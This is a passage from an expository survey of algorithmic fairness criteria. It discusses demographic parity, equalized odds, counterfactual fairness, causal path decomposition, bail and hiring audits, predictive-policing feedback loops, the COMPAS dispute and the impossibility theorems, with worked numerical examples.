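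*Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method for comparing how a model reaches its predictions for different groups. It uses Shapley values, which divide a prediction into the amount that each input added to or subtracted from the average prediction. A second model, the "Equal Treatment Inspector", then predicts each person's group from these amounts. If its AUC is clearly above 0.5, the level expected from guessing, the amounts differ between the groups.

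The inspector can find differences that cancel out in the final score. Suppose that for people in group A, education adds 10 points and experience subtracts 10, while the reverse is true in group B. Everyone gets the same total, but the inspector could identify each person's group from the separate contributions of education and experience.

In a simulation with 10,000 people, one input was correlated with group membership but irrelevant to the outcome. A check of the raw inputs wrongly flagged unequal treatment. The inspector, which tries to predict group membership from the model's explanations, stayed near 0.5, the level of chance, because the model had not used that input. When the input did affect the outcome, the inspector detected it. On US census income data, the inspector distinguished racial groups better from the explanations than a similar check could from the predictions alone.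 Education contributed strongly to the difference.

Despite its name, the method tests for more than equal treatment. Ferrara and colleagues prove that a model can pass only if its predictions have the same distribution in every group. A model that gives a qualification the same weight for everyone will therefore fail if its predictions differ because one group has that qualification less often. In the trainee example, the preparatory course would raise more scores in group A than in group B, and the inspector could use that difference to predict group membership. An analyst can use a failed test to find which inputs to investigate, but the failure doesn't show that the model uses them as stand-ins for group membership.

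The other method, CONDOR, is for rankings whose inner workings the auditor cannot see. It tests whether rank is independent of the protected attribute once the auditor has accounted for features relevant to the task:

1. It measures how similar each pair of people is in rank, in the protected attribute and in the task-relevant features.
2. It removes the part of the similarity in rank and in the protected attribute that the task-relevant features can explain.
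3. It measures the association that remains, on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. It repeats the measurement with artificial protected attributes, 1,000 sets of them in the experiments, generated from the task-relevant features alone. If few of these produce an association as strong as the real one, the ranking probably depends on the real attribute in some further way.

In simulations, CONDOR detected the influence that the researchers had built into the rankings, and detected none when there was none. The researchers also replaced the protected attribute in real datasets with random noise. CONDOR correctly detected no influence, while two of the three rival methods gave false positives.

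The test may miss weaker effects. In rankings of criminal defendants that combined relevant and protected features, it detected no influence from the protected features when they had less than half the weight. Ferrara and colleagues count this as correct, but the rankings were designed to include that influence, so a pass is better read as a failure to detect influence than as proof that there is none.

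They then applied CONDOR to five real datasets, using recorded outcomes as the rankings. Most protected attributes showed no influence, but race had a direct influence in a dataset on income. Calling this influence direct assumes that the auditor has every relevant feature that affected the ranking. If employers also paid for a skill missing from the data, and that skill differed by race, the test could still report a direct influence of race. Conversely, the test will miss a protected attribute's influence if the auditor lists a blind model's proxies for it among the task-relevant features. As with conditional parity, the auditor must therefore choose which features to accept as legitimate.

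### Can anyone change only race or sex?

The attribute-change criterion assumes that a tester can change someone's race or sex and leave everything else unchanged. Critics object that this makes no sense, because race and sex are tied to a person's name, upbringing, neighborhood and career. Someone born into another group would have had a different life, and probably a different application. Regoli and colleagues say that how to treat human attributes as causes is one of the field's open problems, and note that race and gender are more fluid than the fixed categories in most datasets.

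Actual data can make it hard to change only a person's gender. The German loan records combine gender and marital status in one entry, with a single category for married and divorced women but separate ones for married and divorced men. Changing such a woman's entry to "married man" slightly raises her score in Verma and Rubin's model, while changing it to "divorced man" lowers it. In the Austrian algorithm, a tester who changes a woman with care obligations into a man must either remove the obligations, which changes two things, or create a man with an entry the system never recorded for men.

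Galhotra and colleagues run the software on an application, edit one recorded characteristic, and run it again. This experiment is coherent because it changes only the record, not the person, and it shows how the software responds to that change. Audits that swap the names on résumés work similarly, except that they change the race or sex an employer perceives.

The reply succeeds, but it limits what the test shows. If switching the entry for race changes a decision, the system responds to recorded race, whatever race ultimately is. If the decision stays the same, the system may still respond to a name, a dialect or a neighborhood. Someone who thinks race partly consists of such things could reasonably call that racial discrimination. Testers can change several entries together, but they then have to say which belong to the attribute and which are separate facts about the applicant.

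## Criteria for disparities among equally qualified people

To detect systemic discrimination, an analyst compares selection rates among people with the same reference qualification. The result depends on whether the analyst treats that qualification as equal for everyone or bases it on what people can do today or could do at some earlier point.

### Demographic parity

Demographic parity treats everyone as equally qualified and requires equal selection rates:

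P(selected | A) = P(selected | B).

An analyst can report a violation as a difference or a ratio. The trainee model selects 50% of group A and 38% of group B, so the difference is 12 percentage points and the ratio is 0.76, just below the 0.8 of the US four-fifths rule. The two measures can give different impressions, since rates of 4% and 3% have almost the same ratio, 0.75, but differ by only one point. The ratio also depends on whether the analyst counts selections or rejections. The trainee model rejects 50% of group A and 62% of group B, a ratio of 0.81.

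Pooling results across positions can hide disparities within individual positions. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4.2 million applications that one vendor, pymetrics, screened for 156 employers. Across all positions, the vendor's models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But about 11% of individual positions had a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants, and those positions received 26% of applications from Black applicants.

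Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, make two objections to demographic parity. The first is that an employer can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. For example, the trainee employer could keep its present 500 selections from group A, of whom 400 are qualified, and randomly pick 500 people from group B, of whom about 150 would be qualified. This could happen without ill will if the employer had little data on group B.

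Hardt and colleagues' second objection is that demographic parity can rule out a perfectly accurate model. A model that selected exactly the qualified trainees would take 500 people from group A and 300 from group B, and the gap in selection rates would grow from 12 points to 20. They say such a model "can hardly be considered discriminatory", since it matches the actual outcomes. That is right about how the model treats applicants, but it assumes that the actual outcomes are an acceptable starting point. Here, 200 people in group B are unqualified only because a college turned them away.

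### Equal opportunity and equalized odds

Hardt and colleagues propose two criteria that use present qualification instead. Equal opportunity requires equal selection rates among people who are truly qualified (Y = 1):

P(selected | Y = 1, A) = P(selected | Y = 1, B).

Equalized odds adds the same requirement for people who are not qualified. A perfect model would satisfy both. The trainee model also satisfies both, because it selects 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones in each group.

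To see what the criteria cost a lender, Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. They counted a person as defaulting if that person fell at least 90 days behind on any debt over the following 18 to 24 months, and assumed the lender breaks even on people with an 18% chance of defaulting. They then calculated the most profitable thresholds under each rule.

| Rule for setting thresholds | Share of the maximum profit |
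|---|---|
| A separate threshold for each race, with no fairness constraint | 100% |
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

When the lender used one score threshold for everyone, Black people who would not default were much less likely to qualify for a loan than white or Asian people who would not default. Equal opportunity removes that gap and costs the lender less than a quarter as much as demographic parity. Equalized odds is expensive because the scores predict default better for white people, and the lender has to give up that extra accuracy. It also requires a lottery within each race, in which people above an upper threshold always get the loan and those between a lower threshold and the upper one get it with some probability.

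Hardt and colleagues argue that their criteria put the burden of poor prediction on the lender, which can pay for better data, rather than on the group whose members it can't assess well. This is a good argument about incentives, although borrowers may bear some of the burden. Equal opportunity makes it easier for minority applicants who will default to get loans, and a default can hurt the borrower as well as the lender. The lender also has to know each applicant's race to apply the thresholds, so its decisions would fail the attribute-change test.

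### Measuring from an earlier point

Neither equal opportunity nor equalized odds can detect what the college did to the trainees. The analyst can detect it only with a reference qualification from before the college's decision, such as aptitude at the end of school.

| Who counts as equally qualified | Criterion | Group A | Group B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | Demographic parity | 50% | 38% | Fails by 12 points |
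| People with the same qualification today | Equal opportunity | 80% | 80% | Passes |
| | Equalized odds (also compares the unqualified) | 20% | 20% | Passes |
| People with the same aptitude at the end of school | No total discrimination | 80% | 56% | Fails by 24 points |

A formula shows what the 24-point gap depends on. Let *k* be the share of group B's apt members whom the college refused, here 40%. Refusal moves a person from the true positive rate to the false positive rate, so the gap is

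k × (true positive rate − false positive rate) = 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.24.

A more accurate model makes the gap larger. A perfect one would select all 500 apt people in group A and only the 300 in group B whom the college admitted, a gap of 40 points. The employer can therefore improve its predictions and still satisfy equal opportunity while passing on more of the college's discrimination. To reduce the gap without hiring people who can't do the work, the employer has to change something other than the predictions, for instance by offering the preparatory course itself.

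### The same statistics from different causes

All the criteria so far compare rates. Hardt and colleagues prove that such comparisons cannot always reveal why a score differs between groups. They construct two situations in which 88% of one group and 12% of the other will repay a loan.

In the first case, the lender has one input that reflects repayment and another, such as the language spoken at home, that only reveals the group. The most accurate score combines the two, which is statistical discrimination, much like the use of a test score and a group mean by the employer in Phelps's model. In the second case, repayment depends only on wealth, which differs between the groups, so the most accurate score is wealth itself. If discrimination caused the difference in wealth, the resulting disparity is systemic.

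The joint statistics of group, score and repayment are identical in the two situations, so both scores violate equalized odds by the same amount, and no other test based on those three quantities can distinguish them. Even the full set of inputs doesn't help unless the analyst knows what they mean or makes assumptions about what causes what. Hardt and colleagues therefore recommend treating a violation as a reason to investigate rather than as proof of unfairness, and being similarly cautious about a pass.

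### Counterfactual fairness

Causal criteria make those assumptions explicit. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. For a person with inputs *x* and group *g*, the requirement is

P(D_A = 1 | x, g) = P(D_B = 1 | x, g),

where D_A is the decision the person would receive as a member of group A and D_B the decision as a member of group B. The attribute-change criterion holds all other inputs fixed. Counterfactual fairness lets them change too, if group membership affects them.

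Their example is a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one race like red cars more for unrelated reasons, but are no more aggressive. Suppose that a driver's liking for red cars equals aggressiveness in group A, and aggressiveness plus 2 in group B. For a driver from group B with a liking of 5, the calculation has three steps:

1. Infer the background facts from what is known. The driver's aggressiveness must be 3.
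2. Change the driver's group to A and leave the background facts alone.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on group. The driver's liking for red cars would have been 3.

An insurer that bases its price on how much a driver likes red cars would charge this driver less as a member of group A, so the price is unfair. An insurer that subtracts 2 points from the score of everyone in group B would charge the driver the same price in either group. The second insurer is counterfactually fair but fails the attribute-change test, because it uses group membership. Deleting race from its model would make the prices unfair.

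Applied to the trainee jobs, the criterion identifies the 200 people the college refused. If they had been in group A, they would have taken the course and had an 80% chance of selection instead of 20%. The employer could satisfy the criterion by selecting on aptitude at the end of school, which group membership did not affect. If it hired 80% of the apt people in each group, it would hire 400 from group B, but 160 of them would not have taken the course and could not yet do the job.

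The simplest way to build a counterfactually fair model is to use only inputs that the protected attribute does not affect. Few such inputs exist for race or sex, so Kusner and colleagues also describe two methods with stronger assumptions. They tested both on survey data from 21,790 US law students, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and an entrance exam. One method assumes that race, sex and a hidden trait, "knowledge", affect all three results, and makes predictions from an estimate of that trait. The other predicts each student's earlier grades and exam score from race and sex alone, then predicts first-year grades using only how far the student's actual results were above or below those predictions.

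The average size of the errors (root-mean-square error) was 0.873 for a model with all the data and 0.894 for one without race and sex. It was 0.929 for the knowledge method and 0.918 for the other method, about 5% to 6% higher than for the full model. This loss of accuracy is modest, but it is measured against the law school's own grades, which Kusner and colleagues believe are biased.

The results depend on the causal model. The knowledge method assumes that knowledge has the same distribution in every group, which is a version of "we're all equal". If poor schools taught some groups less, the method attributes their lower scores to bias in the measurements and overestimates what they know. That may suit someone who wants to undo the effects of poor schooling, but it would mislead someone choosing which students need extra teaching. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that even experimental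 data generally cannot refute such assumptions, because infinitely many sets of causal equations fit the same observations. They advise treating a causal model as provisional.

They also answer the objection that nobody can change only a person's race. In their view, "changing race" is shorthand for several more specific changes, and each may be possible even if making them all together is not. The analyst still has to decide which changes to include.

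Another dispute is whether counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) argues that it is not. If groups do not differ in background facts such as aggressiveness, a decision that depends only on those facts will have the same selection rate in every group. But equal selection rates do not guarantee counterfactual fairness. Kusner and colleagues point out that a rule could discriminate strongly against half the members of a group and strongly in favor of the other half, and the averages would still be equal.

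### Direct, indirect and spurious paths

An analyst may want to know how much each cause contributes to a gap in selection rates, rather than a single verdict. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2023) divides the gap into three effects. The direct effect comes from the model's use of group membership itself. The indirect effect runs through things that group membership influences, such as education. The spurious effect comes from characteristics associated with group membership but not caused by it, which might include where people live.

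Suppose a lender approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B. An analyst starts with group B and changes one thing at a time.

| Approval rate for the people in group B | Rate | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| As things are | 40% | |
| If the lender treated them as members of group A | 45% | 5 points (direct) |
| If their education and income were also what they would have been in group A | 52% | 7 points (indirect) |
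| Actual rate for group A, whose members more often live in prosperous regions | 60% | 8 points (spurious) |

In symbols, Plečko and Bareinboim write

gap = direct − indirect − spurious.

The last two effects are subtracted because they are measured in the opposite direction, from group A to group B. Here they are −7 and −8, so the gap is 5 + 7 + 8 = 20 points. For the trainee model, the direct and spurious effects are zero, so the whole 12-point gap is indirect. If the college had admitted everyone with the aptitude, the model would have selected 500 people from group B instead of 380.

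The indirect effect includes every difference in education or income that group membership causes, whether through a college's prejudice or through people's own preferences. Systemic discrimination, as Bohren and colleagues define it, includes only the differences caused by other people's discriminatory decisions, unless the researcher chooses to include those preferences in the system.

Plečko and Bareinboim let society and the law decide which paths serve a legitimate business need. An effect along any other path must be zero. Along a permitted path, they argue, the effect on the prediction should equal the effect on the real outcome. The predictions of a lender allowed to consider income could reflect real differences in repayment due to income, but could not exaggerate them.

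The calculation requires the analyst to correctly identify which characteristics affect which others. It also assumes that no unmeasured factor affects both the decision and a characteristic such as education. If family wealth influenced both education and the lender's decisions but was missing from the data, some of its effect could appear under education. Researchers can sometimes calculate a range for each effect without this assumption, but not an exact figure.

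### When nobody knows who was qualified

Equal opportunity seems to require less than the causal criteria, but testing for it requires knowing who was qualified. An employer learns this only about the people it hires. The employer hiring trainees would learn that 400 of its recruits from group A and 240 from group B were qualified, but not that it had rejected another 100 qualified people from group A and 60 from group B. It therefore could not calculate either group's true positive rate.

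Judges deciding on bail have the same difficulty, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) works around this problem using 595,186 New York City cases that came before 268 judges between 2008 and 2013. Judges there are supposed to release most defendants before trial, and the only risk they may consider is that a defendant will fail to appear in court. The paper's measure of misconduct also includes arrests for new crimes before the case ended.

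The judges released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants. Adjusting for the court and time of the hearing reduced the gap from 7.2 to 6.8 percentage points. Some of this gap might reflect a difference in risk, since released Black defendants committed misconduct more often than released white defendants. But the judges chose whom to release, so the misconduct rate among released defendants does not measure the risk among all defendants.

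Arnold and colleagues relied on a rotating schedule that assigned judges to cases almost at random. If one judge had released everybody, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would have been the rate for all defendants. No judge did, but some came close, so for each race the researchers plotted judges' release rates against the misconduct rates of the people they released, and extended the curve to a release rate of 100%. In their main estimate, 34.6% of all white defendants and 43.6% of all Black defendants would commit misconduct if released.

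With those two figures, the missing rates can be calculated. For defendants who would not commit misconduct, the release rate is

(share released who commit no misconduct) ÷ (1 − risk).

Among white defendants, 56.3% were released and committed no misconduct, and an estimated 65.4% would commit none if released. The release rate for white defendants who would commit no misconduct is therefore 56.3 ÷ 65.4, or about 86%. For Black defendants, it is 46.4 ÷ 56.4, or about 82%. A similar calculation for defendants who would commit misconduct gives release rates of 59% for white defendants and 53% for Black defendants. After adjusting for court and time, Arnold and colleagues estimate that the average gap between equally risky defendants is 4.2 points, or 62% of the 6.8-point gap in overall release rates.

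This was the most conservative estimate. Two other ways of extending the curve gave a gap of 5.4 points. The gap would disappear only if the risk among Black defendants were about 52%, far above any of the estimates. Controlling for criminal history and type of charge would have shrunk the 4.2-point gap by 0.7 points, because the disparity arises partly from judges' use of those facts.

In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021), the same researchers applied the method to an algorithm they had built. It predicted misconduct from the charge and criminal history, without using race, ethnicity or gender. When set to release 73% of defendants, as the judges did, it recommended release for white defendants 10.4 percentage points more often than for Black defendants. Between people with the same potential for misconduct, the gap was 7.9 points. An estimate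 based only on released defendants was 1.2 points lower, so ignoring the missing outcomes would have caused a fairly small error in this case, but the error could be larger elsewhere.

The choice between equal opportunity and equalized odds mattered more, because a test of equal opportunity alone could have missed the disparity. The algorithm's racial gap was not statistically distinguishable from zero among defendants who would not commit misconduct, but there was a clear gap among those who would.

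The method requires that cases be assigned to decision-makers by chance, so that each receives a similar mix, and that some decision-makers select nearly everyone. Many courts meet these conditions, but most employers do not. The method also cannot correct for bias in how the outcome is recorded. Misconduct in these studies includes new arrests, and police may arrest Black people more readily for the same behavior. Arnold and colleagues say they take such earlier discrimination as given, so even a gap of zero would not show that bail decisions were free of its effects.

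Biased labels can make a model appear to satisfy equal opportunity when it doesn't. Suppose supervisors recognize all 500 qualified trainees in group A but only 200 of the 300 in group B, and record the other 100 as unqualified. A model trained on these records might select 80% of the people recorded as qualified and 20% of the rest in each group. Measured against the records, it satisfies equal opportunity, but it selects only 160 + 20 = 180 of group B's 300 qualified people, or 60%, compared with 80% in group A.

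### Feedback loops

Some disparities develop because a model's decisions affect the data that later versions learn from. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but the police have recorded 60 crimes in the first and 40 in the second. Each month they divide 100 patrols between the districts in proportion to recorded crime, and half the patrols in either district find a crime. The first month adds 30 crimes to the first district's records and 20 to the second's. The new totals are 90 and 60, so the first district still has 60% of recorded crime, and more months of data will not correct the error. If the police instead send every patrol to the district with more recorded crime, the totals after ten months will be 560 and 40.

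In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018) showed mathematically that, in the proportional version, nearly all patrols eventually go to one district if it has even slightly more crime than the other. Crimes that residents report weaken the effect but do not remove it. To correct it, they make a discovered crime less likely to enter the data when police were more likely to be in that district. In the example, the model would count 40% of the 30 crimes found in the first district and 60% of the 20 found in the second, or 12 in each.

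A test of the model in any one month could easily miss the problem, because with proportional patrols the forecast that 60% of recorded crimes will come from the first district is correct every time. To find the loop, an analyst has to compare the records with a measure of crime that does not depend on where the police go, such as a survey of victims.

### Rejection by many employers at once

Other disparities appear only across organizations. If ten employers use the trainee model, each can show a true positive rate of 80% in both groups. But the model gives each person the same answer every time, so the 160 qualified people it rejects are rejected for all ten jobs. If the employers used ten unrelated models with the same error rates, a qualified person's chance of ten rejections would be about one in ten million.

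*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) calls this pattern outcome homogenization and proposes that it increases when organizations share components of their systems. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) recounts the case of Kyle Behm, who applied unsuccessfully for many jobs before learning that the employers all used the same algorithm. The algorithm had apparently detected a mental health condition and lowered his score because of it.

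Repeated rejection was more common in the pymetrics data than it would be if decisions were independent. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as planning and willingness to take risks, and a model for each position recommends them or not. Bommasani and colleagues treat "not recommended" as a rejection, since a human is unlikely to look at the application afterwards. The average rejection rate was 42%. Of people who applied for four positions, 10% were rejected for all of them, compared with about 3% if decisions at that rate were independent. Of those who applied for ten, 4% were rejected for all of them, compared with about 0.02%.

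Employers rarely used the same model. The vendor used 42 models at more than one company, but few applicants were assessed by the same one twice. More likely, different models gave similar weight to the same facts. Most of the games are the same for every position, and the vendor reuses an applicant's results for 330 days. In an earlier study, other researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies that did not all use the same vendor. The share of applicants rejected everywhere was close to what independent decisions would produce.

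People who find a job tend to stop applying, which weakens comparisons based on how often people applied. A simulation avoided this problem by having 495 of the vendor's models score 939 randomly chosen applicants, whether or not they had applied for those positions. Every applicant was recommended by at least 52 models. But when the simulated applicants applied only for positions similar to their real choices, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

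The data do not show how many of the repeatedly rejected people would have done the jobs well. Using a greater variety of models would not create more jobs, so some people would lose offers they now receive. But it would make one model's mistake about a person less likely to lead to rejections by several employers. An individual employer cannot detect these repeated rejections from its own records, but a vendor that can recognize the same applicant at different companies can.

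## Why the criteria cannot all be met at once

A fairness requirement can't include every criterion from the last two sections, because almost no useful model can meet them all when the groups have different base rates. Researchers worked this out during a dispute about COMPAS, a program that courts in the United States have used to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime.

### The COMPAS dispute

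COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) compared defendants' scores from Broward County, Florida, with whether they had a new arrest within two years. It counted a score of 5 or more as "higher risk". A positive here is an unfavorable result, so a false positive is a defendant rated higher risk who had no new arrest in that period.

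| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share with a new arrest (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those with no new arrest (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those with a new arrest (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among those rated higher risk (positive predictive value) | 63% | 59% |
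| No new arrest, among those rated low risk (negative predictive value) | 65% | 71% |

ProPublica concluded from the error rates that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a higher-risk rating meant about the same for both groups, since 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants rated higher-risk had a new arrest. Northpointe's reply relied on predictive parity, which requires the positive predictive value to be equal across groups.

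Both calculations are correct. COMPAS gave a higher-risk rating to 805 Black defendants who had no new arrest. ProPublica divided this number by the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest, which gives 45%. Dividing the same 805 by the 2,174 Black defendants with a higher-risk rating gives Northpointe's measure, 37%, which is close to the 41% for white defendants. Some critics thought ProPublica's cutoff was too low, but when ProPublica counted only scores of 8 to 10, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be falsely rated high risk.

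In *Technical Response to Northpointe*, ProPublica's journalists defended one of their analyses as limited to people with two years of follow-up. Matias Barenstein found in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) that the journalists had applied this limit only to people with no new arrest. Correcting the mistake lowers the overall rearrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2% and changes the predictive values, but it hardly affects the error rates, which are calculated separately for people with and without a new arrest.

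### Error rates against predictive values

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that Northpointe could not have satisfied both sides. Let *p* be a group's base rate, PPV its positive predictive value, and TPR and FPR its true and false positive rates. In a group of N people, there are TPR · p · N true positives and FPR · (1 − p) · N false positives. By the definition of PPV, there are also (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive. Combining these gives

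FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · TPR.

If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose COMPAS had had its overall PPV of 61% and TPR of 63% in both groups. The base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so the false positive rates would still have been about 42% and 26%. Most of the gap that ProPublica reported would therefore have remained even with predictive parity.

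The trainee model has the opposite problem, because its equal error rates force the predictive values apart. Rearranging the identity gives

PPV/(1 − PPV) = p/(1 − p) · TPR/FPR.

The model selects 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones in both groups. Group A has equal numbers of qualified and unqualified applicants, so the ratio of qualified to unqualified among those selected is 4 to 1, which is a PPV of 80%. In group B, the ratio is 3 to 7 among applicants and 12 to 7 among those selected, which is a PPV of 63%. To raise group B's PPV to 80% while still selecting 240 of its qualified applicants, the employer would have to select only 60 of its 700 unqualified applicants instead of 140. The false positive rates would then be 20% in group A and 9% in group B.

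The conflict does not arise for a model that never selects an unqualified person, because its PPV is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in every group, but few models achieve this.

### Scores and selection rates

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved that a risk score can meet three conditions at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the prediction is perfect. The first condition is that the score is calibrated in each group. The second is that people who have the predicted trait get the same average score in each group. The third is the same requirement for people who lack the trait.

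The proof can be short. The average of a calibrated score across a group is the group's base rate, *p*. If people with the trait score *a* on average and people without it score *b*, then

p = p · a + (1 − p) · b, so b = (1 − a) · p/(1 − p).

When *a* and *b* are the same in two groups with different base rates, both groups can satisfy this equation only if *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, so everyone with the trait scores 100% and everyone else scores 0%. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) calls the two exceptions "degenerate cases".

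If the trainee employer turned its yes-or-no results into calibrated scores, the applicants it now selects would score 80% in group A and 63% in group B, and those it rejects would score 20% and 10%. Qualified applicants would therefore score 68% on average in group A but 52% in group B.

Yet if the employer selects everyone who scores above 50%, it makes the same selections as before, with equal error rates. In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Claire Lazar Reich and Suhas Vijaykumar require the scores to be calibrated and the decisions based on them to have equal error rates, while the impossibility theorem concerns a single output that must meet both conditions. However, changing the threshold can make the error rates unequal. If the employer raised its threshold to 70%, it would select 500 people from group A and nobody from group B.

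Demographic parity conflicts with equalized odds for a different reason. A group's selection rate is p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR, so if the error rates are equal, the gap in selection rates is

(p_A − p_B) · (TPR − FPR).

For the trainee model, this is 0.2 × 0.6, or 12 percentage points. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, conclude that both criteria can hold only if base rates are equal or the model selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, as a lottery would. They credit a 2020 paper with a similar result and use a mortgage example to show what it means for auditors. In the example, 33% of experienced workers and 10% of young workers would repay on time. If a bank selects 30% of each group, including 70% of those in each group who would repay on time, it also selects 26% of the young workers who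 would not, but only 10% of the experienced workers who would not. An auditor who compared only selection rates, as some Dutch investigations have done, would miss this difference.

Demographic parity also conflicts with calibration. If scores are calibrated within each group, each group's average score equals its base rate, so the average scores of two groups must differ by as much as their base rates do.

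### What a tolerance allows

Real requirements allow small differences, and the theorems have approximate versions. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) gives one in which the unavoidable gap grows in proportion to the difference in base rates. For a calibrated score,

|p_A − p_B| · (average error in group A) ≤ p_B · |d₁| + (1 − p_B) · |d₀|.

The average error is the average distance between the score and the true outcome, which is either 1 or 0. Among people who have the trait, d₁ is the gap between the groups' average scores, and d₀ is the same gap among people who lack it.

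The COMPAS base rates are 12 points apart, so with an average error of 0.4, at least one of these gaps must be about 5 points or more. An average error of 0.1 would lower that minimum to about 1 point. The calibrated trainee scores have an average error of 0.32 in group A, which makes the minimum 0.2 × 0.32, or 6.4 points. This employer therefore could not meet a five-point limit without better predictions. The same limit might be achievable with similar base rates or an accurate model.

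### Is only one of the criteria about fairness?

Nobody disputes the mathematics, but the conflict matters less if fairness never required one of the conflicting criteria. Brian Hedden defends a version of this view in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). He imagines people in two rooms, each holding a coin with a known chance of landing heads. A program gives each person a score equal to that chance and predicts heads if the score is above 50%. The following figures are invented.

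| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of heads for 50 people | 80% | 60% |
| Chance of heads for the other 50 | 20% | 40% |
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 60% |

The argument runs as follows:

1. If a criterion is necessary for fairness, every perfectly fair program meets it.
2. The coin program is perfectly fair, because it uses each coin's exact chance and ignores the room.
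3. The program violates equalized odds and predictive parity, and with other coins it would violate demographic parity too.
4. None of these criteria is therefore necessary for fairness.

The model is still calibrated, since a score of 60% means a 60% chance in either room. The base rates in this example are equal, so it also shows that equal base rates make the criteria compatible but do not guarantee that a model meets them.

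The weak point in Hedden's argument is that step 2 may not fully carry over to real systems. Past discrimination did not determine which coins room A got, and no real risk score is known to equal a person's true chance. The argument shows that unequal error rates are not always unfair, but they may still be good evidence of unfairness in a system whose scores and history are open to doubt.

Hinsch argues for a single predictive criterion from the decision-maker's point of view. A bank doesn't know who will default, so it can't estimate an applicant's risk of being misjudged from a rate that applies only to people whose outcome is known. Hinsch appeals to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle of total evidence, by which a sound estimate uses all available information, including the model's prediction. Hinsch therefore measures the risk by how often people with the same prediction are misjudged,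 and concludes that procedural fairness requires equal predictive values. If base rates differ, this leads to unequal error rates, which Hinsch treats as a possible problem of distributive justice rather than of procedure.

Hinsch favored error rates in an earlier article but now thinks that was a mistake, partly for a practical reason. If several conflicting criteria are equally valid, companies can go "fairness shopping" and choose the one that costs them least.

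Hinsch considers an airline passenger who knows he isn't carrying a bomb. For him, the false positive rate is the chance that security will wrongly stop him. Hinsch answers that security staff can't be required to act on what only the passenger knows. That is reasonable for staff at the checkpoint, but less so for someone auditing the system afterwards, who knows which passengers were harmless and can check how the wrongful stops were distributed among them. The coin example is also a problem for Hinsch, because the program fails his criterion even though it treats everyone according to their exact chance. Calibration and equal predictive values are different requirements, and Hedden's argument supports only calibration.

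Hellman defends error-rate comparisons in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). Predictive values concern what to believe about a person with a given score, but fairness is usually about how to act. Acting on a score means weighing false positives against false negatives. Hellman argues that if the ratio between them differs between groups, we have reason to suspect that the decision-maker gives less weight to one group's interests. COMPAS made about three false positives for every two false negatives among Black defendants, and about three for every four among white defendants.

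Defendants might care more about these errors than about what a score means, because the errors can lengthen their sentences. Chouldechova analyzes a simple rule under which a higher-risk rating adds ten months to a sentence. Among defendants who would not be arrested again, Black defendants would then serve about 2.1 months more on average than white defendants. If the rating leads to help instead of punishment, the same difference could benefit Black defendants.

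Hellman rightly regards an unequal ratio of false positives to false negatives as a warning sign, not as unfairness in itself. The trainee model makes one false positive for every false negative in group A, and seven for every three in group B. But the employer uses the same rule for both groups, and the error rates are the same in each. The ratio differs only because the base rates do, so it doesn't show that the employer values one group's interests less than the other's.

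### Choosing causal paths instead of a formula

Plečko and Bareinboim think the choice between demographic parity and predictive parity is a false dichotomy. Their method leads to demographic parity if society and the law accept none of the causal paths from group membership to the decision, and to predictive parity if society and the law accept all of them. Accepting only some paths leads to a criterion in between. Plečko and Bareinboim define predictive parity broadly enough to include calibration.

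In the trainee example, the average calibrated scores are 50% in group A and 30% in group B. If the employer may consider who completed the preparatory course, it can keep this 20-point difference, because it matches a real difference in present qualifications. If the college's discrimination makes that unacceptable, the averages must be equal.

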